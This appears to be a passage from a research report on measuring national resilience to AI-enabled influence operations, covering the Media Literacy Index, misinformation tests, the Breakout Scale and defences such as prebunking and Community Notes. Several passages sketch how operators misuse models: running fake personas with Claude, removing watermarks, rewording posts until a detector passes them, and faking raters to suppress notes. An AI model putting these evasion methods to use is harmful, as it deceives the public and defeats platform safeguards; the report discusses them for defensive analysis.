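*The Media Literacy Index 2026* (2026), from the Bulgarian research organisation Open Society Institute – Sofia, covers far more countries. The index has been published since 2017 and now ranks 41 European countries, with scores from 0 to 100. An expanded version adds Australia, Canada, Israel, Japan, South Korea and the United States.

Education makes up 45% of the score, media freedom 40%, trust in other people 10% and e-participation (the use of digital technology to take part in politics) 5%. Most of the education score comes from PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds. Readers can recalculate any country's total by multiplying each published indicator score by its weight and adding up the results.

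| Indicator | Weight | Finland | Points | United States | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press freedom, Freedom House | 20% | 73 | 14.60 | 59 | 11.80 |
| Press freedom, Reporters Without Borders | 20% | 73 | 14.60 | 41 | 8.20 |
| PISA reading | 30% | 64 | 19.20 | 70 | 21.00 |
| PISA mathematics | 5% | 61 | 3.05 | 52 | 2.60 |
| PISA science | 5% | 69 | 3.45 | 63 | 3.15 |
| University and college enrolment | 5% | 73 | 3.65 | 51 | 2.55 |
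| Trust in others | 10% | 89 | 8.90 | 56 | 5.60 |
| E-participation | 5% | 65 | 3.25 | 72 | 3.60 |
| Total | 100% | | 70.70 | | 58.50 |

The published totals are 71 for Finland and 59 for the United States. American teenagers read better than Finnish ones by this measure, so Finland's lead comes from its freer press and its citizens' greater trust in each other.

Denmark, Finland, Ireland and the Netherlands share the top score of 71, followed by Norway with 70 and Estonia with 69. Kosovo comes last with 16, just below Albania and North Macedonia with 19 each. The institute reports that Finland lost the first place it had held since 2017 to Denmark by a minimal margin, but the ranking lists all countries with the same rounded score in alphabetical order. The indicator scores, which are also rounded, give Finland 70.7 and Denmark 70.6, so Denmark may be listed first only because of alphabetical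 order.

The United States ranks 18th of the 47 countries in the expanded Media Literacy Index, in the second-best of five groups, along with Germany and the UK. Humprecht and colleagues considered it the most vulnerable country in their study. The results differ largely because the Media Literacy Index includes the quality of education but not polarisation, populism or market size, while Humprecht and colleagues do the reverse. Neither choice is obviously wrong, and neither index comes with an independent record of successful deception that could show which is more accurate.

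### Changes between 2023 and 2026

Between the 2023 and 2026 editions of the index, the Netherlands gained 7 points, Montenegro gained 12 and Finland lost 3. An error in the data caused almost all of the Dutch and Montenegrin gains, so they are little evidence that either country became more resilient.

The index gives every country from Luxembourg to the Netherlands the PISA results of the next country in the alphabetical list. The Netherlands has New Zealand's reading score of 501 instead of the 459 reported in the OECD's *PISA 2022 Results (Volume I)* (2023). Montenegro has the Dutch score of 459 instead of the 405 listed in The Hechinger Report's *Reading rankings PISA 2022* (2023). The error probably began with Luxembourg, because it is not among the participants in the OECD's *Annex D. Overview of Performance Trends*.

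Using the correct results for all three subjects and the index's own scale gives very different changes:

| Country | Reading score in the index | Actual reading score | Published change, 2023–2026 | Corrected change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 501 | 459 | +7 | about +1 |
| Montenegro | 459 | 405 | +12 | about +1 |
| Malta | 411 | 445 | −5 | about +2 |
| Moldova | 405 | 411 | −1 | about 0 |

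The Netherlands would fall from joint first place to eighth, where it was in 2023. Montenegro hardly rose, although Open Society Institute – Sofia called its rise a significant jump and wondered whether the country could sustain it.

Correcting the error would not solve a deeper problem, which is that standardised scores only compare countries with each other. If trust in each of the three imaginary countries fell by 20 percentage points, from 30%, 50% and 70% to 10%, 30% and 50%, their scores would still be −1, 0 and 1, and the index would not change.

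Something similar happened with reading. The 2023 edition had to use PISA results from 2018, and the 2026 edition uses those from 2022. In those four years, Finland's reading score fell by 30 points and Iceland's by 38. The Dutch score fell from 485 to 459 (NL Times, *Dutch kids reading, maths, and science skills declining*, 2023), yet the Netherlands was one of the biggest improvers in the index. Worldwide, the OECD found only four education systems that improved in reading, maths and science. Yet the average index score of the 41 countries was 49 in both editions.

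Teenagers' reading continued to decline in most industrialised countries between 2022 and 2025, as Sawchuk (2026) reports in *Reading Ability Craters on PISA International Exam*. In the Netherlands, the share who read too poorly to function in society rose from 33% to 39%, according to DutchNews.nl (2026). *US students' reading scores take a dive, new data shows* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the American reading score dropped by 14 points. If no other country's score had changed, that drop would lower the United States' index score by about 2 points. Because most other countries' reading scores fell too, its index score may fall by less or even rise.

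Finland's loss of 3 points therefore shows only that it did worse relative to the other countries. To find out whether a country became more or less resilient, a reviewer would have to check the original data for each indicator. But a fifth of the index comes from Freedom House's press freedom scores, which were last published in 2017, so neither the index nor the original data can reflect later changes to a country's press.

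### Predictors, weights and missing indicators

The institute acknowledges that it measures predictors of media literacy and may not measure media literacy itself. It also warns that the link between education and resistance to falsehood is not simple, because educated people also look for information that confirms what they already believe. None of its indicators measures how many people believed a false story or how quickly anyone corrected it.

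The institute compares its scores with two other sets of data. People in countries that score well tend to worry more that Russia's invasion of Ukraine threatens their own country's security, and fewer of them avoid the news. Bulgaria scores 32, and 63% of its people sometimes or often avoid the news. Neither pattern shows that people in high-scoring countries are harder to deceive. People may also worry about Russia because of their country's history. Georgia, which fought a war with Russia in 2008, scores only 20, but its people are very worried.

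The institute also sets its weights by its own judgment, not from evidence about which characteristics protect people most. It gives reading 30% and trust in others 10% because it considers reading more important. If those two weights were swapped, Iceland would rise from 58 points to 66 and Estonia would fall from 69 to 65. Iceland would then rank above Estonia, which is currently eight places ahead.

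PISA also tests people too young to represent the voters in the next election. The teenagers who took the test in 2022 were about 19 in 2026, and most voters had left school long before. Better schools may eventually make the electorate more resilient, but better test results are weak evidence of how today's voters would react to a forged recording.

None of the eight indicators, or of the seven conditions of Humprecht and colleagues, concerns AI. An open model that wrote fluent Albanian for the first time might make Albania easier to target, but Albania's score would remain 19. The index would also not reflect many improvements in defence. The institute recommends teaching media literacy from an early age, as Finland does, but it has no indicator for this. A country's score could stay the same even if it introduced those lessons, trained its election officials to check recordings and persuaded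 platforms to remove fake accounts faster.

### What a release reviewer can learn

Large differences on these indices are probably real. Denmark does better than Albania on all eight indicators of the Media Literacy Index, so no choice of weights could reverse their order. A reviewer looking for countries that might need extra help before a release could reasonably start with those near the bottom.

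The separate indicators are more useful than the totals because they suggest what kind of help might work. Turkey scores 49 for reading but 0 on both measures of press freedom. North Macedonia scores 5 for reading but 48 on the measure by Reporters Without Borders. In Turkey, a developer sharing detection tools might work with independent newsrooms, since the authorities could use such tools to control the press. In North Macedonia, it might do more good by providing material that people with weak reading skills can follow.

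The scores can't be used to estimate how much harm a release would do. Denmark's 71 points are more than twice Turkey's 30, but this doesn't mean that Danes are twice as hard to deceive. Kosovo's zero for reading marks the bottom of the scale and doesn't mean that nobody there can read. The indices lack the figures needed to estimate how many additional people a release would mislead, such as the share of operations that gain an audience. They also contain no evidence for choosing a score above which a release would be safe.

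National averages also hide differences within a country. Estonia scores 69, but an operation in Russian would target a minority that may use different media and trust different institutions. Many countries have no score. CopyCop has begun to publish in Swahili, but neither index covers any African country. A reviewer could collect the same indicators there, but would still need to test people and institutions directly to learn whether they can recognise and stop an influence operation.

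## Measuring resilience by tests, exercises and real attacks

Researchers can measure resilience directly by testing whether people can tell true news from false, timing how quickly platforms and officials react to a campaign, or tracking how far an operation spreads. Any one of these measures alone could mislead, because a country whose people do well on a news quiz may still take a year to notice a network of invented journalists.

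### What individuals know

Asking people how well they recognise false news is easy, but it reveals little about their ability. *The OECD Truth Quest Survey* (Lesher, Pawelec and Fogarassy, 2024) asked adults in 21 countries how confident they felt and then tested them. Those who felt confident judged 61% of claims correctly, compared with 60% for those who did not.

In *Building Resilience to Misinformation*, Qian, Shen and colleagues (2026) combined self-ratings with questions that have a correct answer. Their Digital Media and Information Literacy Scale covers digital technology and news, and separates what people know from what they can do.

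| | Digital technology | News and information |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, self-rated | Familiarity with terms such as "phishing" and "algorithm" (6 items) | Understanding of how journalists work (4 items) |
| Skill, self-rated | Ability to solve technical problems and learn new tools (4 items) | Habit of checking news before believing it (4 items) |
| Knowledge, objective | True-or-false statements, such as "Reverse image search is a feature that flips images horizontally" (8 items) | Multiple-choice questions, such as what to make of an advert for cholesterol-free sunflower oil (8 items) |

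No plant oil contains cholesterol, so the right answer is that the advert is misleading.

Qian and colleagues tried a longer list of questions on 499 Americans and dropped or rewrote those that worked badly. They then gave the revised scale to 501 more Americans and 498 Singaporeans. The self-rated questions worked similarly in both countries, although Singapore's media are more centralised and its people trust the news more.

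To test whether the scale predicts how well people spot fake news, the team also asked participants to judge whether 16 news posts were real or fake. They got about 10 right on average, compared with the 8 expected from guessing. The scale's scores, together with age and gender, explained about 20% of the variation in how many posts people judged correctly, and most of this came from the objective questions. By the published figures, someone one standard deviation above average on those questions would judge about one more post correctly, while the same lead in self-rating would add only a fifth of a post. People who used many social media platforms rated themselves higher but scored lower on the objective questions.

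That is a respectable result for a short questionnaire, though it leaves four-fifths of the differences unexplained. The scale also has no objective questions about skill, so people who say they check the news score higher whether or not they do. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that the objective questions were too easy for many participants, who came from online panels and were probably more media-literate than the general public.

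### Why a test must reward belief in true news

Maertens, Götz and colleagues (2023), in *The Misinformation Susceptibility Test (MIST)*, had people judge 20 headlines, ten real and ten false. They generated the false ones with GPT-2, which OpenAI had at first held back. One false headline blames government officials for manipulating the weather to cause storms. A real one reports that Hyatt will remove small bottles from its hotel bathrooms.

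The test gives separate scores for rejecting false headlines and accepting true ones, as well as for a general leaning towards distrust or naivety. Some invented results show why the separate scores matter:

| Respondent | False headlines rejected (of 10) | True headlines accepted (of 10) | Total (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distrusts everything | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Believes everything | 0 | 10 | 10 |
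| Usually judges well | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Student before a course on fake news | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| The same student afterwards | 9 | 5 | 14 |

If the test contained only false headlines, the person who distrusts everything would get a perfect score. The student has become more suspicious but no better at telling true from false. The course would still look like a success on such a test, because the student now rejects nine false headlines instead of six.

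The balance of true and false items also affects the total score. In Truth Quest, which 40,765 people completed in early 2024, 36 of the 54 claims analysed were false. If participants saw true and false claims in that proportion, someone who answered "false" every time would have scored 67%. The average was 60%, and Finland, the highest-scoring country, reached 66%. Lesher and colleagues report that Finns recognised 56% of the true claims, the same as the international average, while Americans did best with 63%. Finland's lead therefore comes entirely from rejecting false claims, and it would shrink if both kinds counted equally.

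Truth Quest is still the most useful of these tests for comparing countries, because participants saw claims in a format that looked like a social media post and did not have to report whether they had seen false news before. It also casts doubt on the country indices. Lesher and colleagues found no significant correlation between its scores and PISA results, which make up 40% of the Media Literacy Index, although with only about 20 countries to compare, they could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

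To keep the comparison fair, the team excluded claims about the participating countries and about widely known or controversial topics such as the war in Ukraine. An influence operation would be likely to choose these subjects. Participants spotted 74% of the false claims written by GPT-4, 10 percentage points more than for human disinformation. But there were only six such claims, and the team made only cosmetic edits to them. An operator could generate hundreds and keep the most convincing, much as Maertens and colleagues generated thousands of headlines with GPT-2 and discarded most of them.

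Small differences in any of these scores are hard to interpret. The median American scored 14 on the Misinformation Susceptibility Test and the median Briton 13, but Maertens and colleagues found that the test's performance varied more with the company that recruited the participants than with their nationality. When people took the test again after eight or nine months, the correlation between their two scores was a moderate 0.58. If a country's average rose by one point, its government would need to check whether a change of survey company explained the rise.

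### Timing platforms and institutions

Platforms and public institutions have to detect a campaign, work out who is behind it and respond, for example by removing accounts or warning voters. It makes sense to time each step separately, because a platform can remove a network of accounts without knowing who runs it, and a government may know who is responsible for months before it says so publicly.

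The time taken to expose or disrupt known influence operations varies widely. The Internet Research Agency organized rival rallies in Houston in May 2016, and their Russian origin came to light in November 2017, a year after the election. OpenAI announced its bans on the Iranian operators behind the invented journalists in October 2026, 15 months after their first article. In the campaign against Sanae Takaichi, by contrast, the operators themselves reported losing almost 200 accounts within days.

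An average of detection times would be too optimistic, because it leaves out campaigns that nobody has found yet. Suppose investigators discover three campaigns after two, four and six months, an average of four months. If a fourth has been running unnoticed for two years, the average for all four is at least nine months. The starting date is often uncertain too. Nimmo (2020), in *The Breakout Scale*, notes that investigators seldom find an operation at its start and must work backwards with incomplete data.

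The value of a faster response also depends on how quickly the attack spreads. If a forged recording reaches most of its audience on the first day, a platform that cuts its response time from seven days to three achieves little. A better measure than response time would be the share of the eventual audience that saw the material before anyone responded.

Another possible measure is the share of fake accounts that a platform removes before they reach real users. This share is hard to measure because nobody knows how many fake accounts there are. A platform that removes 900 of the 1,000 it knows about can report 90%, but if it has missed another 1,000, the true share is 45%.

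A method ecologists use to count fish in a lake could help estimate how many fake accounts go undetected. Suppose two teams search a platform independently, one finding 100 fake accounts and the other 80, with 40 on both lists. The second team has found 40% of the first team's accounts. If it found the same share of all fake accounts, there are about 200 in total, including 60 that neither team found. This is probably an underestimate, since accounts that are hard for one team to find are likely to be hard for the other.

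A platform could test how well it catches fake accounts by letting auditors create a known number of harmless ones and count how many survive long enough to gain real followers. Auditors could also use the test to check whether the platform catches fake accounts as well in Swahili as in English.

For election authorities and newsrooms, the closest equivalent is an exercise. The organisers might present a forged recording of a candidate two days before an imaginary vote, then note how long participants take to reach someone who can check it, who speaks to the public, and whether what they say is correct. The organisers should also include a genuine recording that looks suspicious, just as a headline test needs true headlines, because otherwise an authority that calls every recording fake would pass.

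Exercises can expose practical failures, such as two agencies each waiting for the other to make a statement. A good result is harder to interpret, because participants know to expect something and because they may handle one forged recording well but miss fake accounts that spend six months making friends in a local group.

### How far an operation spreads

Nimmo designed the Breakout Scale for investigators who need to judge an operation while it is still running. They can see whether its message spreads from where the operators planted it into new communities, but they usually cannot survey its audience and may not know what it was trying to achieve. The scale has six categories, and the Russian theft and leak of Democratic Party emails in 2016 shows how an operation can move from lower to higher ones.

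| Category | What it means | The emails in 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The message stays in one community on one platform | Russian military intelligence invents a "hacktivist" to publish the stolen emails |
| 2 | It spreads to other communities on one platform, or appears on several platforms without spreading further | The persona attracts followers |
| 3 | It spreads among several communities on several platforms | Users carry the material to other platforms |
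| 4 | Mainstream media report it | The operators pitch the leaks to journalists |
| 5 | A celebrity, politician or similarly prominent figure amplifies it | WikiLeaks offers to host future leaks |
| 6 | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence | The party chair, Debbie Wasserman Schultz, and other senior staff resign |

Nimmo places the operation as a whole in Category 6 and describes its successive breakouts, which correspond roughly to the lower categories. He adds that most Category 6 operations involve genuine stolen documents. A test of whether people can recognise false headlines would reveal almost nothing about a country's defences against such operations. A more useful measure would be whether its journalists ask who leaked the documents, and why.

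Operations can also fall back down the scale. The Internet Research Agency was at the top in late 2016, but by October 2019 it was active on a single platform and spread only a little beyond its starting points. Better defences may have contributed to this fall, but the agency may also have had less money or chosen different aims.

The scale rates potential impact, so an operation can be in a high category without having had much effect. Nimmo puts the Houston rallies in Category 6 because the organisers invited people to bring firearms. Fewer than a dozen anti-Muslim protesters came, facing about 60 counter-protesters, and nobody was hurt. He considers the rating right for an investigator who finds such a plan beforehand and would need to act urgently.

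The categories are not a direct measure of resilience, because hostile coverage of an operation also counts as a breakout. Such coverage still brings the message to new people. After a terrorist attack in London in 2017, several British tabloids reported an anti-Muslim tweet by a Russian account, and much of the coverage was critical of the account. An operation may therefore rise to Category 4 because a country's newspapers exposed it, when it would have stayed in Category 2 if they had never noticed it.

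Some influence operations don't need to spread widely. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2026) cites a commercial service that used Anthropic's Claude to run fake personas for political clients. Anthropic concluded from such cases that investigators also need ways to assess operations that build relationships and join communities. The paper proposes a framework that also covers conversations between people and AI, and information held within the models. This matters for open weights because better models would make fake accounts that build relationships over time cheaper to run.

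### Simulating the same society with and without an attack

The Breakout Scale and response times do not show what would have happened without the operation. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) argues that only a change in behaviour, measured against that baseline, counts as rigorous evidence of influence. Researchers can rerun the same election without the operation only in a simulation.

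In *IO Factory*, Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026) built an artificial social network in which language models play all the users. In their main runs, 10,000 simulated civilians posted, followed each other and read their feeds. Another 1,000 accounts belonged to operators, who took guidance from a hidden manager and worked through ten phases, from studying the population to evaluating the results. The team then ran a matched baseline with the same civilians and platform rules, but without the operators or their manager.

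They measured the difference between the outcomes with and without the operators. For example, if average trust in public institutions falls from 5.0 to 4.5 with the operators and from 5.0 to 4.8 without them, the campaign accounts for 0.3 points of the decline. Comparing only trust before and after the campaign would attribute the full 0.5 points to it.

The campaign lowered trust in public institutions by 0.336 points on a scale from 0 to 10 over 13 matched pairs of runs. In a separate set of 13 pairs, it raised trust in Russia by 0.130 and support for eating insects by 0.132. These last two effects were almost identical, but the civilians posted roughly three times as much about Russia as about insects. If real societies behave similarly, how much people discuss a topic is a poor guide to how far their opinions have moved.

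However, the size of the effects depends on the researchers' assumptions. Whenever a civilian encounters a post, another language model rates how persuasive it is. The program multiplies this rating by several other numbers, including the civilian's trust in the source and an update rate that the researchers set in advance. Doubling that rate would roughly double the effect. The campaign was also enormous, with one operator for every ten civilians, which would mean a million operators in a country of ten million people.

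Olejnik and colleagues state that their results "do not estimate real-world persuasion". The baseline shows what the operators changed inside the simulation, but not whether real people would react the same way. The simulator could be useful for rehearsing attacks and deciding which defences deserve a real trial. The team lists fact-based counter-campaigns, platform moderation and inoculation among the defences that could be added, but its published runs tested none of them.

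### What a release decision would need

Suppose a developer is considering whether to publish a model that can run convincing Kenyan accounts in Swahili for months. The developer would need to know how well Kenyan users, platforms and newsrooms cope with that kind of attack, and whether this has changed since the last model came out. A national media literacy score would not help much, but parts of a more specific measure already exist.

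| Requirement | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A stated threat | Exercises and simulations can specify one | The headline tests cover false news in general |
| Outcomes under attack | The Breakout Scale and records of response times | How many people changed their beliefs or behaviour |
| Repeated measurement | Some national surveys | A series that also covers platforms and institutions |
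| Separate results for vulnerable groups | Results by age, income and education | Many language minorities and people who are rarely online |
| Evidence that the score predicts harm | Links between one test and another | Links to what happens in a real operation |

UNDP's *Media Literacy Index of Ukrainians* (2026) presents the sixth annual round of a survey that began in 2020, so researchers can follow changes before and during the full-scale Russian invasion. Interviewers questioned 1,612 people face to face, which reaches some people who would never join an online panel. But the survey leaves out people over 65 and those in the occupied territories, who may be especially exposed to Russian propaganda.

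Reporting results by group can expose weaknesses that an average hides. In Truth Quest, Americans under 35 scored 53%, lower than any other age group in any country, while those over 45 scored 61%. But the American version was only in English, so it did not measure how well people who get their news in Spanish would cope with a campaign in that language.

The biggest gap is the lack of evidence that a score predicts harm. Qian and colleagues showed that their scale predicts how people judge a set of news posts, and Maertens and colleagues showed that their test predicts performance on other sets of headlines. In both cases, participants knew that some of the items might be false, a warning people don't get when scrolling through a feed. A stronger study would test people before an election, record what they see on social media, as Eady and colleagues did in 2016, and check whether those with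 low scores are more likely to believe an operation's claims or act on them. If low scorers are no more likely to do either, raising scores would not make a release safer.

Undetected attacks make the same question harder to answer for whole countries. If one country faced 25 operations and found 20, while another faced 50 and found five, official figures would make the second country look four times as safe. If the second country got better at finding operations, its record would look worse. Publishing honest figures also carries a risk, because operators could learn from them which countries are slowest to detect operations.

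Realistic tests on the public could fill some of these gaps, but they raise ethical problems. If people know which posts are part of the test, they may not react naturally. If they don't know, researchers are deceiving them about politics and could influence a real vote. Truth Quest showed participants the correct answers at the end, which is easy when everyone is taking a survey but much harder once a participant has shared a false post with friends who never agreed to take part.

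As a compromise, researchers could ask volunteers for permission to add invented posts to their feeds over several weeks, without saying which ones. The posts could be about a fictional dispute, and researchers could disable sharing and issue corrections afterwards. Companies already do something similar when they send their staff fake phishing emails. But volunteers might be warier than other people, and a fictional dispute would not appeal to the loyalties that real propaganda exploits. Institutions are easier to test this way. For example, an editor could let outsiders send the newsroom a forged document on an undisclosed date, provided that someone there can stop it before publication.

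## Which defences work and how much they help

A defence can keep an operation's posts from reaching people, make people harder to persuade, or correct false beliefs afterwards. Researchers know much more about persuasion and correction than about reach, because they can show a video to a few thousand volunteers, but only a platform can decide which fake accounts to delete. The amount of evidence behind a defence is therefore a poor guide to its importance.

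### Checking and removing accounts

An operator who wants to pose as a hundred different people first needs a hundred accounts. Platforms can make this harder by asking new users for a phone number or an identity document. Later they can look for and delete accounts that share equipment or coordinate their posts.

Phone checks are often cheap to pass. Anton Dek and colleagues at the University of Cambridge tracked websites that sell access to phone numbers for this purpose. They reported in 2025 that passing one check cost about $0.10 on average with a British number, $0.26 with an American one and $4.93 with a Japanese one. A thousand accounts would cost about $100 with British numbers and almost $5,000 with Japanese ones. A state agency could easily afford either sum, but the Japanese price might deter a small group.

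The evidence on removing fake accounts comes from individual cases, such as the campaign against Sanae Takaichi. That campaign lost accounts quickly and failed, but its posts might have attracted no readers even if the accounts had stayed online. To measure the effect of removal, a platform would have to delay removing a random half of the fake accounts it detected, which it would struggle to justify during an election.

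Open models can give every fake account its own style and history, which defeats checks that look for copied text, but they can't supply a phone number or a new device. Checks that require something scarce should therefore hold up better than checks on writing. However, they also burden genuine users, especially dissidents who can't safely show a platform their identity documents.

### Marking and detecting AI content

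Operators who run open weights can leave out the labels and hidden marks that hosting companies add. Tse and colleagues write that users can remove even a mark built into the weights, by fine-tuning the model or editing the weights directly. Without these labels and marks, fact-checkers can't recognise AI-made material as quickly, and investigators have one less clue to where it came from.

Marks on genuine material are harder to defeat than labels on fakes, because an operator can leave off a label but can't easily forge a broadcaster's digital signature. Signatures are most useful to newsrooms and courts that check them, and they do little for someone who sees an unsigned clip in a group chat.

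When AI-written posts are rare, most of the posts that detection software flags can be human. Suppose a modern detector caught 95% of AI-written posts, as OpenAI's did with GPT-2, and wrongly flagged 5% of human posts. If 100 of 10,000 posts came from an AI-run operation, the detector would flag 95 of them along with 495 human posts, so fewer than one flag in six would be correct. An operator with a copy of the detector could also reword each post until it passed.

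Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would not identify propaganda, because many honest people write with AI. Detection is more useful as one clue among several when investigators already suspect a network.

### Prebunking

Prebunking, which is modelled on vaccination, warns people that someone may try to manipulate them, explains one of the tricks and shows a harmless example. *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues, 2022) tested five 90-second videos made with Google's Jigsaw unit. The videos covered emotional language, incoherent arguments, false choices between two options, scapegoating and personal attacks.

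In six online experiments with 6,464 Americans, people who watched a video became better at telling manipulative posts from neutral ones, by 0.28 to 0.68 standard deviations. Their decisions about what to share improved less, by 0.10 to 0.34 standard deviations, and not all of these gains were statistically significant.

The team then ran two of the videos as adverts on YouTube, where about 967,000 people watched at least 30 seconds. Within a day, some of these viewers and a control group answered a question about which manipulation technique a headline used, giving 22,632 answers in all. Viewers recognised the technique about 5% more often than the control group, just below the smallest effect the team had decided in advance to treat as meaningful. A view cost about $0.05, so each additional person who recognised the technique cost roughly a dollar, if those who answered were typical viewers.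 Every headline in the test was manipulative, so the trial could not show whether viewers had also become suspicious of ordinary headlines.

*Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*, a 2026 study of Instagram users aged 18 to 34 in the UK, tested a 19-second video about emotional manipulation. Afterwards, 60% of the treatment group answered a quiz question correctly, compared with 38% of the control group. Five months later, the figures were 66% and 44%.

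These results call for caution because the treatment group included only people who had watched at least half the video, about 12% of the 375,597 whom the campaign reached, and fewer than 1% of that group answered the quiz. Instagram's advertising system also did not allow full random assignment. The apparent effect of 19 seconds of video did not shrink at all in five months, and part of the explanation may be that people who watch such videos differ from people who skip them. The campaign paid $8.25 per thousand showings, or about $0.16 for each person who watched half the video.

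Other research has found that the effect fades. Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, followed a total of 11,759 people in five experiments for up to a month. They tested a text about the scientific consensus on climate change, a game in which players spread invented misinformation, and the video on emotional language. Some participants received a reminder after eight or nine days. The table gives the effects in standard deviations.

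| Format | Immediately | After 8–9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with a reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Game | 0.78 | 0.24, not significant | Not significant | Not significant |
| Video | 0.30 | Not measured in this experiment | 0.23 | 0.44 with the best reminder |

How well people remembered what they were taught was a better predictor of the lasting effect than how motivated they felt to resist manipulation. The most effective reminder for the video explained again how to spot emotional manipulation. A reminder that only repeated the warning about misinformation added little, so campaigns that mainly warn people about misinformation are probably a poor use of money.

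How long the effects last remains uncertain. Maertens and colleagues conclude that the video can work for a month, but they also describe video effects that lost significance within two weeks. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, cites effects that lasted three months or more with reminders.

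### From recognising a trick to ignoring it

People who can identify emotional manipulation in a quiz may still share it when they are scrolling quickly. In *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with 3,832 participants, showing the emotional-language video partway through an imitation feed. When the feed contained real tweets, the video made no meaningful difference to what people liked or shared. It reduced sharing only when researchers had written every post in the feed to test this technique, and then by a modest 0.16 standard deviations.

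The test with real tweets may have been too demanding, because an emotional tweet can be honest, and learning to recognise manipulation gives people no reason to ignore honest tweets. *Psychological inoculation protects against the social media infodemic* (McPhedran, Ratajczak and colleagues, 2023) used real misinformation posts in a simulated feed with 2,430 people in the UK. Prebunking reduced engagement with those posts more than tags that marked them as false did.

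The best trial on a real platform did not settle the matter. Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, aimed adverts at 967,640 users of X and looked at what they posted. In the first of two campaigns, 0.47% of the tweets with links led to unreliable sites in both the treatment and control groups. But X's privacy rules meant that only about 7.5% of the targeted users could have seen the adverts, so the trial is weak evidence either way. Roozenbeek and colleagues also found that they could obtain significant effects in opposite directions by changing the number of hours they analysed, so a single positive result from such data may be unreliable.

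An operator could easily have an open model rewrite every post in a calm tone to avoid the techniques that prebunking teaches people to recognise. This might even make the posts more persuasive, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that messages full of factual claims persuaded people most. A video about outrage and scapegoating offers little protection against a polite, detailed article that makes false claims.

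### Lessons, tips and reminders

A school course can teach people to recognise false information over months, whereas an advert has only seconds. *Countering Misinformation Early*, by Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues, reports a field experiment with 13,500 students in 583 villages in Bihar, India. The researchers worked with a state government agency to test a four-month course on health misinformation. Students assigned to the course became significantly better at telling true from false information and relied less on unreliable sources. The comparison includes students who missed lessons, so it realistically estimates the effect of offering the course.

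The benefit lasted at least four months after the course ended and extended to political misinformation, which the lessons had not covered. The students' parents also became better at judging information. This is the strongest evidence for any educational measure because it comes from ordinary classrooms in a poor region, while most of this research uses American online panels. However, the study measured only answers to researchers' questions, and most of the students can't vote yet.

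A lesson on checking sources should be harder for operators to get around than a lesson on one rhetorical trick. But operators can still create sources that pass the checks students have learned. For example, they can use an open model to fill a fake newspaper with years of plausible articles, which students will find when they look it up.

Tips and reminders are much quicker to deliver. In 20 older experiments with 26,863 participants, reminding people to think about accuracy reduced their intention to share false headlines by 10% compared with a control group. *Battling the Coronavirus 'Infodemic' Among Social Media Users in Africa* (Offer-Westort, Rosenzweig and Athey, 2023) tested 40 combinations of measures on Facebook Messenger users in Kenya and Nigeria. Tips and accuracy reminders helped, but warning flags on posts had no effect. Defences that work in Britain or the United States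 may therefore fail elsewhere.

Separate studies use different headlines and questions, which makes their results hard to compare. *Combating misinformation*, a comparison led by the psychologist Lisa Fazio, tested nine measures in the same setting on 33,233 Americans, using true, false and misleading headlines about health and politics. Many of the measures, including accuracy reminders, literacy tips, prebunking and corrections, could improve people's judgements of accuracy and their decisions about sharing. A government or platform can therefore reasonably choose a measure it can deliver widely, without waiting for researchers to identify the best one.

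### Fact-checks and crowd-written notes

There are too few professional fact-checkers to check most posts. Corrections from ordinary users in the replies are more common, but they have small effects, even when they link to a professional fact-check.

X's Community Notes is meant to combine scale with some quality control. Volunteers write short corrections with sources, and other volunteers rate them. A note appears under the post only if enough raters with different political perspectives find it helpful, according to R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*. This makes it difficult for one side to misuse notes against the other, but it also blocks many accurate notes on divisive subjects. Meta introduced its own version in April 2025, based on X's open-source software, according to the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas (DDIA).

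Community Notes work fairly well once they appear. In a study of 237,677 posts on X, with more than 431 million reposts in total, a visible note reduced further spread by more than half. But over 90% of notes are never published, according to DDIA figures reported by Fortune (2025). Published notes took an average of 14 days to appear in 2025, down from more than 100 days in 2022. A few very slow notes may inflate that average, but even a day can be too long. If a post already has 80% of the reposts it would have received without a note, a note that halves the rest prevents only 10% of the total.

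More volunteers would help Community Notes. ISD's *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025) found that many notes receive few or no ratings, and that contributors rarely see any result from their work. AI could write more of the notes. R Street Institute's *New R Street Study* examined 423,915 notes by human volunteers and 24 active AI accounts from September 2025 to March 2026, and found that the AI writers outperformed the humans. But faster writing shortens the wait for notes to appear only if enough people are available to rate them. One bot-like account that flagged cryptocurrency scams had submitted more than 43,000 notes by March 2025, and only 3.1% of them appeared.

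Operators could also exploit the reliance on raters. They could use an open model to run some accounts that rate like conservatives and others that rate like progressives, then have both groups reject any note on the operation's own posts. X publishes its software, which lets outsiders check how the system works but also lets an operator rehearse such an attack. Catching it would again depend on how well the platform can find fake accounts.

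### When defences make people doubt the truth

Some measures reduce belief in true information as well as false. In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024), 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong saw imitation Facebook posts with fact-checks, media literacy tips or news coverage of misinformation, then rated the accuracy of true and false claims.

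In the United States, a fact-check that emphasised who had made the false claim lowered ratings of false claims by 0.35 points, but it also lowered ratings of true claims by 0.11. A fact-check that focused on the claim itself did not significantly reduce belief in true information there, but in Poland it did, by 0.16 points. Most of the other measures also increased scepticism in both countries. None had a significant effect in Hong Kong. When the Americans were questioned again a week later, both the benefits and the harms had disappeared.

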